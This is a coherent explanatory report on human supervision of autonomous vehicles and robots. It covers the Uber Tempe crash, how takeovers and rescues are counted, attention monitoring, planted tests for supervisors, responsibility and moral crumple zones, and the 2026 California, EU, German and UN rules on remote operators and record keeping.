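Counting every takeover as a rescue can overstate how often supervisors prevent crashes. Suppose a company's operators take over 200 times in a year and fail to prevent two crashes. By that count, they succeeded in 200 of 202 cases, or 99%. But if simulations show that the cars would have crashed without help in only 20 of the 200 cases, the operators prevented 20 of 22 crashes, or 91%. The other 180 takeovers may have been sensible precautions, but they weren't rescues.

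Some takeovers also cause harm. Before the Tempe crash, an Uber operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. After each takeover, Uber's tablet showed the operator two labels to choose from, one for potentially hazardous situations and one for merely odd software behaviour. The labels were a good start on recording which takeovers prevented harm, but the choice reflected the operator's impression, and the options appeared for only ten seconds.

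A system can become safer even when its rescue rate falls. Suppose a machine makes a dangerous error every 100 hours and its supervisor catches 95% of them, so there is an accident every 2,000 hours. An improved machine makes an error every 10,000 hours, but its bored supervisor catches only half, so there is an accident every 20,000 hours. The system is now ten times safer, but anyone who assumed that the supervisor still caught 95% of errors would wrongly promise an accident only every 200,000 hours.

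### Monitoring attention and shortening shifts

After the crash, Uber installed cameras that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Such a system would very probably have caught the Tempe operator looking away. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. A report of her 26.5-second glance, more than 20 minutes earlier, would have left time to stop the trip.

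Attention monitoring works against phone use and sleep, but the 28% of drivers who hit an obstacle while looking at it show that watching a hazard isn't enough to avoid it. Monitoring shouldn't count as evidence that the supervisor understands what she sees or would act on it.

Uber also cut the maximum time in the driver's seat from ten hours to four, with a break after two. This may reduce fatigue, but the Tempe operator had been driving for about 45 minutes, so neither limit would have affected her. If vigilance can fade within half an hour, a two-hour stretch is still too long for a job in which little happens.

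Swapping supervisors every 30 minutes would fit the vigilance research better, but each swap brings in someone who doesn't know the scene. If the new supervisor first watches alongside the old one for 15 minutes, every half-hour of supervision takes 45 minutes of staff time, or 50% more. The extra time could be worthwhile when a robot works next to people. For a slow robot in an empty building, having it stop and signal for help would make more sense.

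### Practice, displays and planted tests

People in the driving studies took over faster if they had done it before, which is reasonable support for rehearsal. Part of the gain may come from expecting another takeover, and that expectation wouldn't last through months of uneventful work. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or training them on a simulator if that is impractical. Simulators can't reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching general strategies for unfamiliar problems as well as set responses.

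A useful rehearsal for the supervisor in the van would start without warning, in a simulator, with a robot already in trouble. She would have to say what was wrong before touching the joypad. Scoring her diagnosis separately from her driving would show which skill she needed to practise.

Displays of the robot's mode and intent address mode confusion most directly. Grubert and colleagues propose showing in the workspace whether a robot is acting on its own, waiting for approval, following a person's constraint or limiting its movement because it is uncertain. A headset could show this next to the robot, so a person busy with other work doesn't have to check a separate screen. The idea is untested, and a crowded display could easily hide what they need to see.

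The mode display should get its information from whatever is controlling the motors. If it only repeats the last command, it will show "manual" after the supervisor presses the button to take over, even if the robot hasn't switched modes. Bainbridge warned that operators who become skilled with computer displays can lose those displays in an emergency. The supervisor should therefore keep at least one plain camera view that doesn't depend on the software's interpretation.

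There is good evidence from visual search that rarity itself makes people miss things. In experiments that Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people missed about 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Planting test events gives supervisors more to notice, much as airport screening systems insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags.

Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often for this purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. She cites a study in which computer help made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. It is safer to plant something for the supervisor to find, such as a picture of a human arm, while the robot behaves normally. The software should reveal the test as soon as the supervisor responds. It should never run a test when the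 robot is near people, because the planted picture could hide a real person or the supervisor could mistake a real arm for a test.

The results also show how often a supervisor misses an arm. If she misses 6 of 20 planted arms, the system's designers should not assume she will notice 95% of real ones. Twenty tests are too few to distinguish a good supervisor from an average one, so the company should combine results across the team before changing anyone's job.

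### Designs that never need a fast takeover

All these remedies make a takeover more likely, but they don't make it reliable within two seconds. For failures that develop that quickly, Bainbridge thought only a dependable automatic response would be adequate. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the process.

Humanoid robots already balance without waiting for a person, and Nguyen and colleagues note that some adjust their joints about a thousand times a second. Emergency braking near people should also be automatic, even though a person can sometimes do it.

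After the Tempe crash, Uber stopped relying on the supervisor alone to prevent collisions. It kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay before its own software could brake, and let that software brake hard even when this would only make a crash less severe. Uber also changed the software to keep an object's movement history when it reclassified the object. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman. This is weak evidence that it would prevent other crashes, because engineers can usually fix software for a crash they have already studied.

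The supervisor can then concentrate on decisions that can wait. To give her that time, a machine has to ask early enough:

maximum speed = distance at which the machine can detect trouble ÷ warning time the person needs

If dust limits the robot's sensors to 5 metres and the supervisor needs 10 seconds to understand a new scene and respond, the robot should drive at no more than 0.5 metres per second. At 1.5 metres per second, it would have to detect an obstacle 15 metres ahead, which it can't do. If the supervisor needs longer than 10 seconds, the robot should stop by itself before it reaches the obstacle and wait.

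The supervisor still has a reason to watch, because the robot can miss some trouble. But in the corridor it will stop short of most solid things on the floor even if she hasn't looked up. She can then spend a minute deciding whether a pale shape is plasterboard or an arm.

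## Responsibility, records and legal duties

If the pale shape in the corridor is an arm and the robot drives over it while the supervisor is watching, many people would call her responsible. They could mean that she caused the injury, could have prevented it, or has to answer for it.

A robot's operator helped to cause an accident if it wouldn't have happened without something she did, such as clicking on the far end of a corridor to send the robot there. By that test, the engineers who wrote the robot's software helped to cause it too. The operator could have prevented the accident only if she had enough information, enough time and a control that worked. She is answerable for it if others can demand an explanation from her, and perhaps compensation or punishment.

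A company can fairly be held responsible for an injury that none of its staff could have prevented in the moment, because the company chose to use the machine and can insure against the cost. Punishing the supervisor for the same injury would be unfair.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which the nearest person unfairly takes the blame for a system she barely controlled. This protects the system and the company behind it, as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside.

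One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only whether the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame went to the operators, who had relied on that light.

After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Her responsibility is mixed, because she chose to watch a television show but the decision to switch off the car's standard emergency braking was not hers.

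The idea of a crumple zone is a useful warning, but it doesn't settle how little control is too little to hold someone responsible. Anyone who makes a mistake at the controls could claim to be a crumple zone, so investigators have to establish what the person could see and do.

### Two seconds and a dusty camera

In the earlier example, a robot was moving at 1.5 metres per second towards a person three metres away. With a clear picture, the supervisor noticed the person in 0.6 seconds and stopped the robot just in time. If dust on the camera doubles that to 1.2 seconds, her command takes effect after two seconds, when the robot has already reached the person.

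She was watching and did nothing wrong, but she couldn't have prevented the collision. The manager who set the robot's speed could have, because at 0.5 metres per second the robot would have travelled only one metre before it began to brake. If he knew about the dust, he is much more responsible than she is.

The supervisor may have had a better chance ten minutes earlier, when she saw that the camera lens was dirty and agreed to start. Whether that counts against her depends on whether she could have refused without being punished. A supervisor who loses her shift whenever she reports a dirty lens doesn't really have that choice.

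### Meaningful human control

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer a fuller test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They wanted to explain what people mean when they demand that humans stay in control of autonomous weapons and vehicles, and set two conditions.

- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. A robot that should avoid hurting people has to behave differently when the thing on the floor is an arm.
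- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold her to account for its effects.

The robot in the example fails the tracking condition if it would have driven on in the same way towards a person as towards a plastic sheet. The supervisor's stop button doesn't fix this, because she can't press it in time. A robot that slows down for anything it can't identify would do better, even with nobody at the joypad. Having a person at the controls is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control.

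Tracing can fail even if everyone is competent. Suppose the engineer knows that the robot can't recognise a person through dust, but thinks accidents are the supervisor's responsibility. The supervisor accepts that responsibility, but nobody has told her about the robot's limitation. Neither of them meets the tracing condition, which requires one person who both knows the limitation and accepts responsibility. Telling the supervisor before the shift would fix this, provided she can also slow the robot down or refuse to send it.

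Critics often object that these conditions are hard to measure. It is unclear whose reasons count when the fire commander wants speed and the survivor wants caution, or how reliably a robot must respond to those reasons. A person's understanding of what the robot can do is also a matter of degree. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tried to make the idea more practical by proposing four properties in *Meaningful human control: actionable properties for AI system development*. One is that a person's responsibility should match her ability and authority to control the system.

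An employer can test parts of the conditions. It could place a dummy arm in the corridor on some runs and a board on others, and count how often the robot responds differently. It could also ask the supervisor beforehand what the robot will do in ten situations, then compare her answers with what it does. But someone still has to decide whether 95 correct responses out of 100 are enough. In a cluttered place, the test will also leave out facts that nobody thought of, so the conditions are better for finding a gap in an arrangement than for certifying that it has none.

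### California's duties for remote staff

Legal duties are cruder than either theory but easier to check. California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for test vehicles sets out what companies must require of their remote staff, and its *Order to Adopt* for deployed vehicles applies the same duties to cars in commercial service.

A remote driver needs a permit from the DMV and a driving licence held for at least three years. She can have no more than one violation point, and no conviction for drunk driving in the past ten years. The company must train and certify her for each driving task, and explain to the DMV how it will reduce fatigue. A remote assistant needs only a valid licence, plus training and certification for each type of request she answers. The company must also describe how it decides the number of assistants to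 have available.

The DMV confirmed to the California State Assembly that a foreign driving licence meets the requirement, which matters because about half of Waymo's agents work abroad. A foreign licence is poor evidence that an agent knows the American rules on school buses. But the agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin worked in Michigan, so training for each type of request probably matters more than where the licence was issued.

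The rules on working hours have an odd gap. Remote drivers of heavy trucks can drive for at most 11 hours in a 14-hour shift, but the California State Assembly found no such limit for remote drivers of other vehicles. Ordinary taxi drivers in the state must take a six-hour break after 12 hours of driving. The rules for remote assistants don't mention fatigue, although the work may involve long quiet periods.

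Since 1 July, companies have also had to run an emergency telephone line for officials and answer it within 30 seconds. A device in the vehicle must let someone beside the car reach remote staff just as quickly. Whoever answers must have "situational awareness" of that vehicle, which is demanding for staff who don't monitor cars between requests. The time limit applies only to answering the call, so a company could meet it even if its car continued to delay an ambulance.

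### From suspension to smaller penalties

Under the old rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. When Cruise's cars were blocking emergency crews in August 2023, the department instead persuaded the company to halve its fleet. The department can now order such a cut, require a person in the car, or restrict the areas, road types, hours and weather in which a company's cars operate. The November freeway ban was one such restriction.

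A company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data that shows it has fixed the problem. The DMV can impose an immediate restriction before anyone is hurt, but it must first find an "imminent hazard", which the rules define as a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation can finish.

Police can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, but the notice carries no specified penalty, according to the California State Assembly. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car, and the company has 72 hours to send it to the DMV. The DMV therefore depends on companies to report their own violations, and should at least require officers to send it a copy of each notice.

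The rules may still change. The law firm Covington reported in May that the Teamsters union had promised to challenge them in court and that state and federal politicians had promised to overturn them.

### What the new reports count

California used to require an annual report of disengagements, the times when a test car's driving software switched off or a person took over. The California DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it dropped these reports because they gave no meaningful insight into safety. They included precautionary takeovers, so a careful company could look worse than a reckless one.

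Companies also had some freedom over what to count. The old definition, as the California State Assembly gives it, covered failures of the technology and takeovers needed for safety, so companies had to judge which takeovers were needed. In a letter to Waymo, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) cites a former remote operator who claimed to have intervened about 30 times a day. Waymo had reported 21 disengagements for all of 2020. Nobody outside the company could tell whether the two figures described different kinds of intervention.

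The new monthly reports became compulsory 120 days after the rules took effect. If the rules took effect on the day they were adopted, the reports became compulsory on 26 August. The table also includes collision reports and police notices.

| Measure | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | Malfunctions that made a test driver take over | Precautionary takeovers, and failures in cars with no test driver |
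| Immobilisations | Driverless cars stuck in a traffic lane until a person moves them | Stops that end with the car driving on by itself |
| Hard braking | Sudden braking by test cars, including for no recognised object | Cars in commercial service, roads with limits below 35 miles per hour, and failures to brake |
| Collisions | Crashes, in the federal format | Near misses |
| Police notices | Violations that an officer saw | Violations that no officer saw |

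The San Francisco blackout shows how much the definition of an immobilisation matters. Nearly all of the 1,593 stops ended with the car driving on by itself, so Waymo would have had to report at most 63 of them under the definition in the Assembly paper. However, the reporting form has an option for cars that moved on a remote assistant's command, so the DMV may intend to count some of the others. The DMV should clarify whether these count, because a car that blocks a junction for ten minutes does the same harm whoever ends the stop.

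Hard-braking totals are also easy to misread. A test car's braking must be reported if it exceeds 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 metres per second. The total counts stopping for a child the same as stopping for a shadow, and it leaves out cases where the car hits a child without braking. Each report must, however, name the object that triggered the braking.

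None of these measures counts ordinary requests for help. If the Austin school bus case had happened in California, the wrong answer would not have led to a system failure report, immobilisation, hard braking or collision. The DMV would have heard about it only if an officer had seen the car pass the bus or someone had complained.

### European and United Nations rules

The European laws differ mainly in what they expect the supervisor to do.

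| Law | The person's role | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | Watches a mobile machine from a distance, but not all the time | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Oversees a high-risk AI system and can override it | Postponed to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| German Road Traffic Act | Approves a driverless vehicle's manoeuvres and can deactivate its driving function | In force since 28 July 2021 |
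| UN Regulation No. 185 | The duties fall mainly on the manufacturer | Adopted on 24 June 2026, not yet in force |

The Machinery Regulation requires autonomous mobile machines to have a "supervisory function" where relevant. This function must let the supervisor do no more than start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position. It must allow these actions only when she can see the machine and its working area, directly or on a screen. It must also give her a complete and accurate view and warn her of danger. In the dusty corridor example, the supervisor therefore couldn't lawfully restart the robot from the van.

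Requiring a complete view is sensible for a warehouse or a farm, but it fits a collapsed building less well because nobody there has one. The machine must also be unable to operate when the supervisory function is inactive. Read too literally, this rule would stop a robot from retreating by itself after losing its link, so designers and regulators should treat a safe fallback as separate from normal operation.

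Article 14 of the AI Act is broader and vaguer. It requires makers to design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, disregard its output, and stop it. The system must come to a halt "in a safe state", which suits a walking robot better than a rule that its power must be cut. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

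Most of these duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that they will now apply from December 2027 for uses that the EU AI Act itself lists as high-risk, and from August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate. Article 14 won't apply directly to driverless cars, which come under the EU's vehicle approval rules. A robot's maker has to check which law governs its product.

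Germany's law is the most specific. A driverless vehicle must have a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate the driving function and approve manoeuvres. If the vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it stops in a minimal risk condition, proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor approves the manoeuvre if it is safe. She must act when the vehicle alerts her, but doesn't have to watch it constantly. A 2022 ordinance requires her to have an engineering degree or a technician's qualification, far more than California requires of a remote assistant.

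The vehicle must also refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people. This makes the assurance that driverless car companies gave Markey a legal duty, but the duty has the same weakness. The owner must have liability insurance that covers the technical supervisor, so an injured person can get compensation without bankrupting the supervisor. This makes the supervisor less likely to become a moral crumple zone.

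The UN rule comes from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which adopted what *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) reports that manufacturers need a safety management system and a safety case, which is an evidence-backed argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The rule covers cars, buses and lorries, and GlobalAutoRegs lists it as number 185.

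New global rules for self-driving cars will require vehicles to record safety-related data and manufacturers to monitor performance continuously. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that a UN official expected the rules to take effect in January 2027. Identical rules were adopted under two international agreements with different members, so their effect in each country will depend partly on which agreement it has joined.

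### What an operator should record

California requires a test car to store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, and the company to keep the data for three years. That would be useful after a simple crash, but Cruise's car dragged a woman after the first impact, and a recorder that met only this minimum could have missed the dragging. It also wouldn't show what the remote staff saw.

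German law comes closer to what investigators need. The owner of an autonomous vehicle must store data whenever the technical supervisor intervenes, and after accidents, near-accidents, malfunctions and unplanned swerves. The data include the delay on the communication link, the times of approved manoeuvres, and commands sent to the vehicle from outside.

An organisation that wants others to be able to judge its oversight should keep at least these records.

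| Record | How to count it | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Every request, per trip and per hour, with its exact wording | Treating a low number as proof that the machine rarely needs help |
| Response times | From the request to the answer, and from the answer to the machine's action | Giving only the average, which can leave out a few very long waits |
| Refusals | Answers the software rejected and requests a person declined, with reasons | Assuming that every refusal was right |
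| Rescues | Interventions that a replay shows prevented harm | Counting every takeover |
| Wrong answers | Errors that a second person finds in a random sample | Checking only the answers that led to a crash |
| Near misses | Events within a limit set in advance, such as half a metre from a person | Changing the limit after a bad month |

The Markey letter asked Waymo for several of these, including both parts of the response time and the share of sessions in which a person's input changed the vehicle's plan. That share is worth adding because an agent who only confirms what a car was about to do may contribute little to safety.

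The records are most useful together. Suppose a fleet sends 10,000 requests in a month, and reviewers find 5 wrong answers in a random sample of 500. That suggests about 100 wrong answers that month, though the true number could easily be from about 30 to 230. If the software refused 200 answers and 60 of those were wrong, it caught 60 of the roughly 100 errors and acted on the other 40 or so. The other 140 refusals rejected correct answers. Without the sample, a manager might see 200 refusals and conclude that the safeguard was working well.

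Reviewers should also sample ordinary operation for moments when the machine should have asked for help but didn't, because a record of its requests can't include them.

Each log entry should include the image the supervisor saw, its delay, and the number of other machines she was handling. The log should also cover managers' decisions, such as the speed limit they set, and any camera fault they knew about. If it records only the supervisor's clicks, an investigator will have no evidence about the management decisions that left her two seconds to respond.

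Cameras record patients, passengers and people in their homes, so most video should be deleted soon unless something went wrong. Staff may stop reporting near misses if each report leads to a reprimand. American aviation handles this problem fairly well. NASA has collected confidential safety reports since 1976, and pilots who report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

### Safety records and trade secrets

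Companies have reason to keep some of this information private. A rival that knew how often a fleet needed help could estimate the fleet's staffing costs and how close it was to profit. Detailed logs could also reveal where the software fails, which would help competitors and perhaps people who want to block the cars. Tesla therefore has some basis for claiming that its figure is a trade secret.

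Companies can give regulators information that they keep from rivals. In California, a company's safety case must describe response times and give the average and maximum delay between vehicle and assistant, figures that Tesla and Aurora did not give the senator. The company also submits a redacted version, in which it must identify and justify what it wants to keep confidential. The DMV can check the full version even if the public sees only the redacted one.

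Companies can keep camera footage, software settings and the locations of particular failures confidential. They should publish the rate of wrong answers, the longest waits and the number of near misses, because people crossing the road bear the risk and never agreed to it. Rivals would learn very little from these figures about how to build a better car. Companies also published disengagement figures for years, and the industry kept growing.

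The rate at which cars ask for help is the hardest case because it is commercially valuable. Regulators should collect it now, using one definition for every company, and publish it with the rate of wrong answers and an estimate of how often cars fail to ask when they should. A company that made its cars too reluctant to ask would then have a lower request rate but a higher estimate of missed requests.
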